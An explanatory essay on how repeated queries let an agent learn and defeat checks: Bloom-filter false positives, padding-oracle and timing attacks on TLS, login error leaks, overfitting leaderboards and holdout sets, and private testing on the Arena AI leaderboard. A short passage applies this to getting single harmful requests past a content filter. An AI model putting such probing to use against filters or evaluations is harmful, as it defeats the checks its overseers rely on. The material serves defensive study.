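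The program always answers "yes" for an address on the list. Occasionally it also answers "yes" for an address that is not on the list, because other entries happen to have filled all of that address's positions. This error is called a *false positive*, and allowing it greatly reduces the memory the program needs. Storing *n* entries with a false-positive rate of ε takes at least about *n* log₂(1/ε) bits. For 1,000 addresses and a rate of 1%, that is 6,644 bits, or fewer than seven per address.

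Suppose a mail provider uses a Bloom filter as its list of approved senders and marks all other mail as spam. A spammer can email its own account from different addresses and see which messages arrive unmarked. Opening new addresses costs money, and the provider can block any address the spammer abuses, so the spammer wants to find many false positives with few trials. Naor and Yogev also describe a web server that uses a Bloom filter to track which pages it has stored. Each false positive causes a slow, needless disk search. The designers may have planned for one such search in a thousand requests, but an attacker who times the responses might learn to cause one with almost every request.

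The promised rate of 1% applies to an address chosen independently of the filter's random choices, such as which hash functions to use. Those choices then stay fixed, and every answer reveals something about them. An agent can test random addresses and look for a simulated filter that gives the same answers. With 6,644 bits of memory, the filter has 2⁶⁶⁴⁴ possible states. A simulation that is wrong about more than 0.1% of addresses matches the real filter on *t* random tests with a probability below 0.999ᵗ. After about 4.6 million tests, the chance that any of these bad simulations still matches is below 1%.

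Any simulation that fits all the answers is therefore almost certainly right about at least 99.9% of addresses. The agent can search the simulation for false positives without sending any more emails, and about 90% or more of those it finds will also be false positives for the real filter. A spammer might not be able to test 4.6 million addresses, but that figure comes from an argument that applies to any filter of this size, and particular designs may require fewer.

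The agent still has to find a simulation that fits, which could take an infeasible amount of computing. Naor and Yogev proved that a compact filter can resist every efficient adaptive agent if and only if *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Without them, an agent could always work back efficiently from the answers to a matching simulation. If they exist, the enforcer can use them to prevent this.

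Naor and Yogev proved that without one-way functions, an efficient agent could defeat a filter even if an enforcer added randomness in either of two ways. The filter could sometimes answer "yes" by chance, or a second filter could take over from it at an unpredictable moment. The switch makes everything the agent knew about the first filter useless, but the agent can then start learning about the second.

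One-way functions make the repair simple. Before the program stores or looks up an address, it scrambles the address with a secret key. It uses a *pseudorandom permutation*, which works like a pseudorandom function but never turns two different inputs into the same output. However the agent chooses its next address, the filter receives a random-looking string, and the chance of a new false positive stays at 1% plus a negligible amount. The program needs extra memory only for the key. Naor and Yogev built a version using AES that ran essentially as fast as an unprotected filter. AES is a standard cipher, and most modern processors have special instructions for it.

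The spammer can still find false positives by luck, trying about 100 new addresses for each one, but that number no longer falls with experience. Naor and Yogev also designed a filter that needs no one-way functions and withstands even an agent with unlimited computing power, but only for a set number of trials. The filter needs more memory to withstand more trials.

### What if the hard problems turn out to be easier?

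The lock with a random 128-digit code is secure without any assumption about what is hard to calculate, because someone who is told only "no" has nothing from which to calculate the code. Most of the other guarantees depend on certain problems being infeasible to solve, and a new method can make those problems solvable. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on some structured lattices, the mathematical basis of several new encryption standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking those standards and that other findings strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

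Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on versions of the AES cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. The attack does not affect any system in use. A separate discovery does concern algorithms in current use, but it remains secret. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers it valid but sees no immediate threat.

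In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin tries to infer from official advice what this discovery might be. US guidance now discourages some elliptic curves, which are used in another kind of public-key encryption, but still allows RSA with long enough keys. Bellovin takes this as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. If he is right, Angluin and Kharitonov's result still holds for agents with ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and could factor the numbers too.

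Such discoveries are less of a threat to an enforcer than to someone with secrets to keep. A spy can record an encrypted message today and read it decades later, once a better method is available. But a tag on a payment order only has to resist forgery until head office has checked it, and the bank can switch to a different function for future orders.

### Rules about meaning

The repair for Bloom filters, which scrambles each input with a secret key, works because the program doesn't use the meaning of an email address. It would not work for a filter for harmful requests, because that filter could not distinguish a scrambled plan for a burglary from a scrambled recipe.

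Such a filter should also treat similar requests alike, which probably limits how well any enforcer can hide the rule. A request and its close paraphrase will probably get the same result, so the agent learns something about a whole group of similar requests from each trial. This is an inference from how the proofs work, since pseudorandom functions are unlearnable because one output does not help predict the next. A town could use such a function in a speed camera to fine drivers at 71 and 74 km/h but not at 72 or 75. Drivers could not learn that rule by experiment, but the town could not justify treating such similar speeds differently.

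A category such as "harmful" may still be too complicated for an agent to learn completely. But an agent that only wants to get one request through does not have to learn all of it, as Lowd and Meek showed with spam.

Enforcers can sometimes separate the judgement a rule requires from the check that someone has made it. A pharmacist filling a prescription mostly relies on a doctor's decision that the patient needs the drug. If each prescription carries an authentication code, a patient can't forge one by trial and error. But the patient can still learn which symptoms lead to a prescription by visiting several doctors.

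## How do error messages reveal what a check is doing?

A lock with a very long code is easy to open if it shows which digit was the first wrong one. Programmers have repeatedly written software that accidentally leaks similar clues by responding differently to different kinds of wrong input. The best-documented examples are *padding oracles*, which let an attacker read encrypted messages without the key. Since 1998, researchers have been finding them in the software that protects web connections, and several repairs have left old leaks open or created new ones.

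### Why checking the format gives secrets away

Many ciphers encrypt data in blocks of a fixed size, such as 8 or 16 bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255. If a message doesn't fill its last block, the sender adds filler called *padding*. In one common scheme, a message that is three bytes short gets three extra bytes, each with the value 3. After decrypting the message, the receiver sees that the last byte is 3, checks that the last three bytes are all 3, and removes them. If those bytes were 7, 1 and 3, the padding would be wrong, and many programs would report an error.

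An attacker can use that error to learn about a message, even though it reveals none of the message's words. The attacker copies someone else's encrypted message, alters the copy and sends it to the server. Some encryption methods let the attacker predict how a change to the encrypted text will change the hidden text, even though the attacker can't read either. When the server then reports whether the altered copy is correctly padded, it acts as an oracle by giving the attacker a yes-or-no answer about the original.

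*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) calculates how many queries an attacker needs to recover text encrypted with *cipher block chaining*, or CBC, a widely used way of encrypting a long message block by block. The attacker can recover the text one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so finding it takes 128 queries on average, and a block of 8 bytes takes about 1,024. Guessing the whole block at once would mean choosing among 2⁶⁴ possibilities, or about 18 billion billion.

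### The million-message attack

Four years earlier, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* had described a similar attack on RSA encryption. Its main example was SSL, the protocol that then protected web connections and later became TLS. At the start of a connection, the browser chose a random secret, padded it, encrypted it with the website's public key and sent it to the server. Both sides then calculated their other keys from that secret, so an attacker who recovered it could read everything in a recorded connection.

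In this format, a correctly padded secret begins with the bytes 0 and 2. RSA treats the whole padded secret as one large number, and the first two bytes confine that number to a narrow range, just as a six-digit number that begins with 02 must lie between 020000 and 029999. RSA lets anyone multiply the hidden number by a factor they choose, even if they don't know the hidden number. If the server accepts the result as correctly padded, the attacker learns that the multiplied number is in the narrow range, which rules out most values of the original. After a few acceptances, the attacker can choose factors so that each further acceptance roughly halves the remaining range, as in binary search.

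Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack needs about

3/*p* + 16*k*/*q*

queries. Here *p* is the chance that a random message passes the format check, *q* is the chance that it passes if its first two bytes are already right, and *k* is the length of the key's large number in bytes. For a 128-byte number, with *p* at about 1 in 364,000 and *q* at 18%, the first term is about 1.1 million and the second about 11,000. Almost all the work goes into getting the first few acceptances. The halving, which extracts most of the secret, is comparatively cheap.

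The attack lets the attacker use the website's private key to decrypt recorded secrets or sign messages in the website's name, without revealing the key itself. Bleichenbacher also warned that an attacker could get the same information from overly detailed error messages or from the time a server takes to reply.

### Making every error look the same

*Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* (Böck, Somorovsky and Young, 2018) describes how the designers of TLS kept the padding format and tried to hide the result of the check. From 1999, they advised that servers replace a badly padded secret with a random one and carry on. The connection then fails later, when the two sides have to prove that they share the same secret. It would fail at the same point if the padding were correct, because the attacker doesn't know the secret in that case either.

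The first version of TLS didn't make clear what a server should do if the padding was right but a version number inside the secret was wrong. In 2003, three researchers used this gap to build a new oracle. Later versions of the standard added more instructions, and TLS 1.2, from 2008, offered two alternative procedures, each with variations for compatibility with faulty older software.

TLS made CBC encryption harder to attack by encrypting error messages and ending the connection after the first bad message. Vaudenay called a server like this a "bomb oracle". With one guess per connection, an attacker has a 1 in 256 chance of finding one byte. However, some email programs reconnected automatically and sent the same password each time, which gave the attacker a new guess with every connection. The error messages also arrived at different times, depending on which check failed. OpenSSL, a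 widely used encryption library, first checked the padding and then checked an authentication tag, which shows whether anyone has altered the message. If the padding was wrong, it skipped the second check and replied sooner.

Later versions of TLS called for servers to check the tag even when the padding was wrong. But a server can't tell where a message ends if its padding makes no sense, so the standard recommended treating such a message as if it had no padding. The standard described the remaining difference in timing as too small to exploit.

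In *Lucky Thirteen* (2013), AlFardan and Paterson exploited a small difference in how long a server takes to check a message's tag. The time depends on the message's length, which depends on whether the server has removed any padding. The attack is named after 13 bytes of extra data included in the calculation, which happen to produce lengths that help the attacker. In the basic version, an attacker on the same local network as the victim or the server needed about 8.4 million connections to recover one block. AlFardan and Paterson estimated that an attacker who could also run code in the victim's browser would need about 8,000 connections for each byte of a login cookie, the token that keeps a user signed in. Another group had independently noticed the same timing difference but dismissed it as too small to measure over a network.

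An attacker can measure a tiny timing difference because random delays average out over many queries. The random error in the average of 10,000 measurements is about a hundredth of the error in a single one. If a server adds random delays, the attacker needs more queries but can still find the difference, just as randomly wrong answers slow down a binary search without stopping it. Amazon's encryption library s2n used random delays as a second line of defence, but researchers still broke it with variants of the Lucky Thirteen timing attack, according to *Scalable Scanning and Automatic Classification of TLS Padding Oracle Vulnerabilities* (Merget, Somorovsky and colleagues, 2019). OpenSSL's fix for Lucky Thirteen introduced a worse flaw, in which the server sent two different error messages.

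### How much software still leaked?

In November 2017 Böck and colleagues tested whether the 1998 attack still worked on the million most popular websites. Their scanner sent each server one correctly padded secret and several faulty ones, then compared the responses. Some servers sent different error codes. Others sent the same code every time but still revealed whether the padding was correct, for example by sending the error twice or by closing the connection in one case and leaving it open in the other.

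Facebook was among the affected sites. Böck and colleagues used the flaw to sign a message with Facebook's private key, announcing that they had hacked the company. Facebook repaired the error codes within a week. The researchers then found that if they held back the messages that normally follow the secret, the server kept waiting when the padding was correct but closed the connection after certain padding errors. Facebook fixed that within a week too. The original bug was in one of Facebook's own modifications to OpenSSL.

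The attack takes far fewer queries when a server's responses reveal more. Böck and colleagues report that an improved version needs about 10,000 queries on average against the most informative servers and about 18 million against the least informative.

Merget and colleagues ran a similar scan for CBC flaws. They found 93 distinct patterns of leaky behaviour, many of which an attacker could observe without precise timing. Although the error messages were encrypted, anyone watching the connection could count them. Merget and colleagues judged that an attacker could exploit 10,501 of the 18,257 vulnerable servers in practice.

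Some leaks don't appear in network traffic. Ronen, Gillham and colleagues, in *The 9 Lives of Bleichenbacher’s CAT* (2018), examined what an attacker's program can learn if it runs on the same machine as the server. Programs on one machine share a small, fast memory called a cache. By timing its own use of the cache, the program can infer which part of the server's code has just run, and therefore whether the padding was correct.

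Kario (2023), in *Everlasting ROBOT*, returned to timing with better statistics and named the result the Marvin attack. One library he tested, M2Crypto, gives Python programs access to OpenSSL. Turning OpenSSL's error code into a Python error changed the processing time by about 0.6 microseconds out of 155. That was enough to decrypt a message on an ordinary laptop in about nine hours, using 163,000 queries. Repairs to NSS, the library Firefox uses, reduced its timing difference from about 5 microseconds to 60 nanoseconds.

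| Study | What it tested | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| AlFardan and Paterson (2013) | Several open-source versions of TLS | All |
| Böck and colleagues (2018) | The million most popular websites | 2.8%, and 27 of the top 100 |
| Ronen and colleagues (2018) | Nine fully patched versions of TLS | Seven |
| Merget and colleagues (2019) | The million most popular websites | 1.83% |
| Kario (2023) | Five encryption libraries | All five |

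The percentages for websites are rough. Merget and colleagues could test only 627,493 of the million sites, and 2.9% of those were vulnerable. Both scans looked for flaws resembling known ones and ignored small timing differences, so they probably missed some vulnerable servers. Böck and colleagues attribute the low overall share of vulnerable sites in their scan to OpenSSL, which handled the padding error correctly. They attribute the high share among the top 100 to equipment from one manufacturer, F5. The laboratory studies found flaws in a much larger share of the software, but some of those flaws would be hard to exploit over the internet, and the attack by Ronen and colleagues requires access to the machine running the server.

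### Removing the check that leaks

A programmer who wants to hide an error has to make two paths through a program look identical from the outside. The wording of the error, the number of messages, the state of the connection, the time taken and the use of the cache all have to match, and an attacker may be able to exploit a single overlooked difference. A later change to the program, or to another program that uses it, can bring the difference back.

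A safer design rejects an attacker's altered messages before they reach the leaky padding check. ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) explains that a sender should encrypt a message first and then authenticate the encrypted text, but TLS did these steps in the wrong order. With the right order, the server can check the authentication tag before it decrypts anything. An attacker without the secret key can't produce a valid tag for an altered message, so the server rejects the message without looking at its padding. The server can report this rejection openly, because the attacker could have predicted it and so learns nothing from it. Vaudenay had already recommended in 2002 that receivers check a message's authenticity before its padding.

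TLS 1.3, published in 2018, allows only *authenticated encryption*, which combines encryption and authentication so that the receiver rejects altered messages as a whole. It also dropped the RSA key exchange that Bleichenbacher had attacked, in which the browser sent the server an encrypted secret. Instead, the browser and server send each other public values and use them to calculate the same secret. The server no longer has a padded secret to decrypt, so it has no padding error to hide.

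A newer padding format for RSA, called OAEP, appeared in 1998, but adopting it was not enough to prevent attacks, because some programs that used it revealed whether the first byte of the decrypted number was zero. Ronen and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit this with only slightly more queries than the number has binary digits. For a typical key of 2,048 binary digits, that is little more than 2,000 queries, far fewer than the million in Bleichenbacher's attack.

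Servers also have to remove RSA key exchange completely. Only about 6% of TLS connections used it in 2018, but Ronen and colleagues showed that servers that kept it for those connections put their other users at risk. An attacker who can interfere with a connection may be able to make the browser use RSA key exchange by making it appear that the server supports nothing newer. The attacker then has to recover the secret before the browser times out, usually after 30 seconds. Ronen and colleagues showed that this was feasible if the attacker spread the queries over five servers that shared a key.

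Operators kept RSA key exchange to support old equipment. When Böck and colleagues checked which connections to an email server still used it and asked the users about them, all of those users had the mail app that came with old Android phones. A line of Cisco devices supported only RSA key exchange, and the 2017 scan still found hundreds of servers that behaved like them, four years after Cisco had stopped selling them.

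The body that publishes internet standards has since banned RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2. *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2026), published in July, prohibits browsers from offering the method and servers from selecting it, whereas the previous guidance only advised against it. One reason Aviram gives is that new variants of Bleichenbacher's attack appear every few years because the countermeasure is so difficult to implement. The standard was still necessary 28 years after the original attack, which suggests that a flawed method disappears slowly once many products depend on it. Discontinued devices won't be updated to follow the ban, so some vulnerable servers will probably stay online until their owners replace them.

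For software that can't yet drop the old padding, Kario proposes returning a fake message instead of an error. The program calculates the fake from its private key and the encrypted text, so the same input always produces the same fake, and the attacker can't expose it by asking twice. The fake is a deliberate, consistently wrong answer, which an agent can't average away. Kario recommends this method only as a last resort, because it is hard to implement correctly and differences between two programs that share a key but use different versions of the method could expose the fakes.

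### Login pages

Login pages have a simpler version of the same problem. A login page checks whether an account exists and whether the password is right. If the error message differs for an unknown user and a wrong password, an attacker can first find a valid username and then guess its password.

Suppose an attacker has a million email addresses, 20,000 of which belong to customers of a certain shop, and wants to try the 1,000 most common passwords. If the shop's login page shows the same error message for every failure, trying every password on every address takes a billion attempts. If the message reveals whether an address has an account, the attacker can find the 20,000 customers with one attempt per address and then try the passwords only on their accounts, which takes about 21 million attempts in total. Customers of a clinic or a dating service may also want to keep the fact that they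 have an account private.

The *Authentication Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used advice on web security, recommends that a login page show the same general message, such as "Invalid user ID or password", whether the password is wrong, the account doesn't exist or the account is locked. The password-reset page should likewise state that an email is on its way *if* the address belongs to an account. A registration page that shows "this address is already taken" would still reveal that an account exists, so the site can instead show everyone the same message and put the explanation in an email, which only the owner of the address can read.

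Login errors with identical wording can still reveal, through their timing, whether an account exists. Websites store passwords in a scrambled form that is deliberately slow to calculate, so that thieves who steal the list can't test guesses quickly. If a site does this calculation only when the account exists, it rejects unknown users noticeably faster. An attacker could use the difference to find out who the site's customers are, whereas timing in the Dr. Dobb's example gave away parts of the password itself. To prevent this, OWASP advises sites to do the same work whether or not the account exists.

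### What vague errors cost honest users

A customer who mistypes her email address and reads "invalid user ID or password" may assume the password is the problem. She asks for a reset, but no email arrives because the address she entered has no account. A message that the address was unknown would have shown her the mistake. OWASP acknowledges that general messages can confuse people and even drive them away, and suggests weighing this against the application's sensitivity. On a forum that displays its members' usernames, for example, hiding whether a username exists would inconvenience members and protect very little.

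Developers have a similar complaint. When decryption fails, they want to know whether the key, the padding or the message is wrong, but under Kario's proposal, a program that uses the wrong key may receive a random-looking message and no error. Kario replies that getting no error never reliably showed that the key was right, since a wrong key occasionally produces correct padding by chance.

Most error messages don't involve this conflict. A website can tell a user that an email address lacks an @ sign, or that a new password needs at least 12 characters, because these messages depend only on what the user typed and a rule that is the same for everyone. A message needs to be vague only when it depends on something the user isn't entitled to know, such as a stored password or another person's message. People refused a loan or a benefit may also be owed reasons, even if those reasons help some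 applicants game the rules.

The usual compromise is to show the user a general message and record the details in a private log, where developers can read the full error. The message can include a reference number that an honest user can give to support staff, who look up the entry and help after confirming the user's identity. An attacker who sends thousands of faulty requests gets the same general message each time.

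Recording errors in a private log can still leak information to an attacker. Vaudenay considered IPsec, a protocol for encrypting traffic between networks, which silently discards a badly padded message and adds a note to a log. He argued that an attacker might learn something from the silence, or from what the person who reads the log does next. In GnuTLS, another library that Kario tested, the leak probably came from the logging itself, because writing a line for debugging took a little time. Kario tested a version without those lines and found no timing difference in 34 million connections for each of 31 types of message. A program that needs such a log could write an entry of the same length for every request, good or bad, or write the entry after sending its reply.

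## How much can a score or a hidden test reveal before it is spoiled?

Suppose a student can retake an exam with 100 true-or-false questions as often as she likes, but the examiner tells her only her total score. If she changes a different answer each time she retakes it, the total rises or falls by one, so after 101 sittings she knows every correct answer. She can then score 100% without learning anything about the subject.

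People who build prediction programs face a milder version of this problem. To estimate how well a program will do on new cases, they test it on a *holdout set*, data that played no part in building it. The first score is a fair estimate. But if they keep every change that raises the score, they also keep changes that helped only because of quirks in the test data. The score then overstates the program's ability, a problem statisticians call *overfitting*.

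Kaggle, a company that runs prediction competitions, publishes the test cases without the answers and divides them into two parts. Competitors can submit predictions repeatedly, and a public leaderboard ranks them by their scores on the first part. Kaggle uses the second part only once, for the final ranking, so competitors can't tune their predictions to its scores. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) reports that comparing the two sets of scores often reveals significant overfitting to the first part.

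### Where the usual guarantee breaks down

If competitors wrote all their submissions before seeing any scores, a leaderboard could handle a huge number of them. For *k* submissions and *n* randomly drawn test cases, the chance that any score differs from the true value by more than ε is at most

2*k* · exp(−2ε²*n*).

By Hoeffding's bound, the chance that a single submission's score is off by more than ε is at most 2 · exp(−2ε²*n*), where *n* is the number of test cases. The chance that at least one of *k* submissions has such an error is at most the sum of their separate chances. With 4,000 test cases and 95% certainty, one score is within 2.1 percentage points of the truth, a thousand scores are all within 3.6 points, and a million are all within 4.7.

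The first step fails when submissions are adaptive. Hoeffding's bound requires the test cases to be drawn at random and to have had no influence on the submission. Earlier scores give a competitor information about those cases, and the next submission may depend on it. If it does, the bound no longer applies to that submission, so the sum in the second step is also invalid.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a score can mislead after one adaptive step. A competitor submits many sets of random answers to the same yes-or-no questions. About half of them score slightly above 50% by luck, and the competitor combines these by majority vote, which adds up their small advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of random submissions and *n* is the number of test cases. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 test cases, the score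 is about 61%, but the same competitor would still get only 50% on new cases. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimals, but rounding would have to be coarser than about 1.6 percentage points to have an effect here.

### A leaderboard that mostly repeats itself

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, publishes a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by more than a fixed margin η. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. Suppose η is one percentage point and a competitor's best error rate is 20%. A submission with an error rate of 19.4% leaves the board unchanged. If the error rate is 18.7%, the board shows 19%, because the Ladder also rounds scores to the nearest multiple of η.

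The proof that this works counts all the submissions a competitor could make. Under a fixed strategy, the replies so far determine the next submission. The possible submissions therefore form a tree that branches only where the leaderboard could give different replies.

With the Ladder, a short note is enough to describe any history of replies. It only has to list when the score improved and what it became, since at all other times the board repeated itself. An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by η at most about 1/η times, so the list is short. Blum and Hardt calculate that the note for *t* submissions never needs more than

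*B* = (1/η + 2) · log₂(4*t*/η)

bits. With *B* bits one can write at most 2ᴮ different notes, so the tree contains at most 2ᴮ submissions. The strategy determines all of them before the organiser draws the test cases, even though nobody knows yet which ones the competitor will actually make. The guarantee for fixed submissions therefore applies again, with 2ᴮ in place of *k*.

For η = 0.01 and 1,000 submissions, *B* is about 1,900 bits. An ordinary leaderboard that gives 1,000 scores to four decimals can reveal about 13,300 bits, because each score has about 10,000 possible values and log₂ 10,000 is 13.3. With 10,000 submissions, the ordinary leaderboard's total rises tenfold to about 133,000 bits, while the Ladder's total rises only to about 2,200 bits.

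### A budget in bits

An organiser can use these bit counts to work out how many test cases are needed. Each bit of feedback doubles the number of submissions that the guarantee has to cover, so keeping the error within five percentage points requires about 139 extra test cases per bit. The Ladder's 1,900 bits therefore require about 264,000 test cases, and the ordinary board's 13,300 bits require about 1.8 million. Test sets this large protect against the worst possible competitor, and most real competitors would extract far less information.

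The same accounting works for feedback other than scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that *k* bits of feedback can raise the chance of a misleading result by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. They use this to design a check that answers only "fine" or "not fine" and shuts down after a set number of "not fine" replies. An agent that nearly always passes such a check learns very little from it. A thousand yes-or-no answers could normally carry 1,000 bits, but if at most ten of them can be "not fine", 78 bits are enough to describe any possible sequence of answers.

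Blum and Hardt also compare how errors grow with the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote trick produces an error proportional to √(*k*/*n*). With a well-chosen margin, the Ladder's error is at most proportional to the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by at most a quarter. No leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than one proportional to √(log *k*/*n*), even if every submission is fixed in advance.

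### The Ladder in practice

A good margin is hard to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically. It publishes a score only if the improvement is large compared with the random variation between the two submissions. They adapted the majority-vote trick to do more damage and tried it on this version with 4,000 hidden answers. The ordinary leaderboard's score quickly drifted away from the true score, while the Ladder's stayed within the range that chance alone would explain.

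Blum and Hardt then reran a real Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle had. In the top ten of the final ranking, only the sixth and eighth places changed. The Ladder therefore did little harm to honest competitors, but the result doesn't show that they needed it, because the original leaderboard had hardly overfitted. Blum and Hardt suggest that some leaderboards avoid overfitting because competitors already treat them like a Ladder, using them only to see whether their latest attempt is clearly better than their previous best.

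Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, found a way to overfit the Ladder itself. Each improvement on the board reveals that the latest change helped on the hidden cases. An agent can try many ingredients for a model, keep the one that produced the last improvement and start another round with it built in. In a simulation with 1,000 ingredients, none really connected to the outcome, ten rounds lowered the error on the public board to about 0.4. The expected error on new cases was about 1, no better than always predicting the average.

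The finding is compatible with Blum and Hardt's theorem because the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. The simulated board had only about 40 test cases and the agent made almost 10,000 submissions, so the theorem's margin of error is larger than the whole scale from 0 to 1, whatever the value of η. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also used a version of the Ladder that decides by a significance test, and Blum and Hardt had described their own use of such a test as mainly heuristic. The danger is greatest in fields like medicine, where data are scarce. Chaibub Neto and colleagues got similar results with brain scans from 628 people in an Alzheimer's study, about a third of whom made up the public board.

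Their repair is to have the board publish an average score over several random resamplings of the test cases, which makes small improvements harder to detect. This version overfitted less, but the organiser has to choose the number of resamplings carefully. Too few make the score too noisy to guide honest competitors, and too many let the agent detect small improvements again.

### A holdout set for repeated use

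Scientists often need more than a record of their best result so far. They may want to use the same data to answer many questions, such as whether a gene is linked to a disease, and use each answer to choose the next question. This is called *adaptive data analysis*. Dwork and colleagues developed a *reusable holdout* for it, called Thresholdout.

The analyst can study one part of the data, the training set, without restriction, but can consult the holdout set only through a program. For each question, the program compares the answers from the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the holdout answer is close. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering. The program also adds a little noise to the comparison, so the analyst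 can't find the exact point at which the reply changes.

The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a method for publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members. It guarantees that changing any one person's record barely alters the probability of any answer. The first paper by Dwork and colleagues proved that this also limits overfitting. If no single record has much influence on the answers, an analyst who sees only the answers can't tailor a hypothesis to the quirks of particular records.

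To test their program, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The simulated analyst picked 500 features that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them. With an ordinary holdout set, this useless model appeared to be over 63% accurate. With the reusable holdout, the analyst no longer overfitted, although the reported accuracy could be off by up to four percentage points. Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires, so this result is encouraging but not guaranteed by their proof.

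### Limits near *n*² questions

The number of adaptive questions a dataset can support depends on how the enforcer answers them. If the enforcer gives exact averages over *n* cases, the limit is roughly proportional to *n*. After about that many answers, an agent can reconstruct almost the whole dataset and then ask a question that gets a misleading answer. If the enforcer adds independent noise to every answer, the limit rises to roughly *n*², so doubling the dataset quadruples the number of questions.

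Two papers, Hardt and Ullman's *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) and Steinke and Ullman's *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014), showed that no practical method can do much better. They consider an agent that already knows the population the data come from and is trying to get a wrong answer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than *n*² of this agent's questions. Cryptographic hardness, which protects an enforcer who has a secret key, helps the agent here. Methods that can answer almost exponentially many questions do exist, but their running time grows exponentially with the number of features in the data.

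The Ladder avoids this limit because it only has to report the best score so far accurately, not the score of every submission. The reusable holdout can also answer more than *n*² questions, as long as only a limited number of them involve overfitting. An organiser who insists on giving every competitor an accurate score for every attempt can't rely on either exception.

### Private tests of AI models

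Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, is the best-known leaderboard for AI models, and it has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can enter a question, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site calculates ratings with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assigns each AI model a strength π and estimates the chance that model *i* beats model *j* as πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to beat it about 64% of the time.

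*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million comparisons and found that developers could gain from repeated testing even with fresh questions, which should make overfitting difficult. Some had tested many unreleased versions under false names and then published the score of only one. In March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main board, or 43 including a separate board for images. Google had ten between January and March. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

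A developer who publishes the best of many scores benefits from luck as well as quality. To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI developer Cohere, submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, were 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

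LMArena, which runs the board, disputed much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap. They do, but a developer who can publish the higher of two equal models' scores still gains from chance. Each rating had a margin of about 20 points in either direction. If that is a 95% interval and the errors are independent, the highest score among 27 identical copies would on average be about 20 points too high.

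The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report their simulation's result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replies that the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, argues that it conflates gains from finding a better version with gains from luck. According to the note, helping developers find better versions is part of what a leaderboard is for, so only the gain from luck is an error, and it shrinks as votes accumulate.

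LMArena's objection to the simulation is sound, but it doesn't settle whether developers should be able to hide their other scores. LMArena pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison replied that developers can still try dozens of models and release only the one with the highest score. LMArena also says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit private versions if there is capacity.

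Developers also collect questions from the board's users through private tests. When Singh and colleagues went from one private version to three, their share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old questions are useful because many come back. Of those from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and compared them with a model from Meta on 500 questions taken from the Arena.

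| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Meta's model | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training more than doubled the win rate without improving general knowledge. LMArena objects that an AI judge, not human voters, decided these comparisons, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be different. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at the kind of question a leaderboard's users ask without improving elsewhere.

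### How many hidden tries can a lead survive?

Outsiders rarely know how many versions a developer tested. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many undisclosed versions a developer could have tested before chance became a plausible explanation for a published lead. The answer depends on how similar the versions are. Versions that always get the same questions right would give the developer only one real try. Under the paper's assumptions, 27 related versions count as 5 to 19 independent ones.

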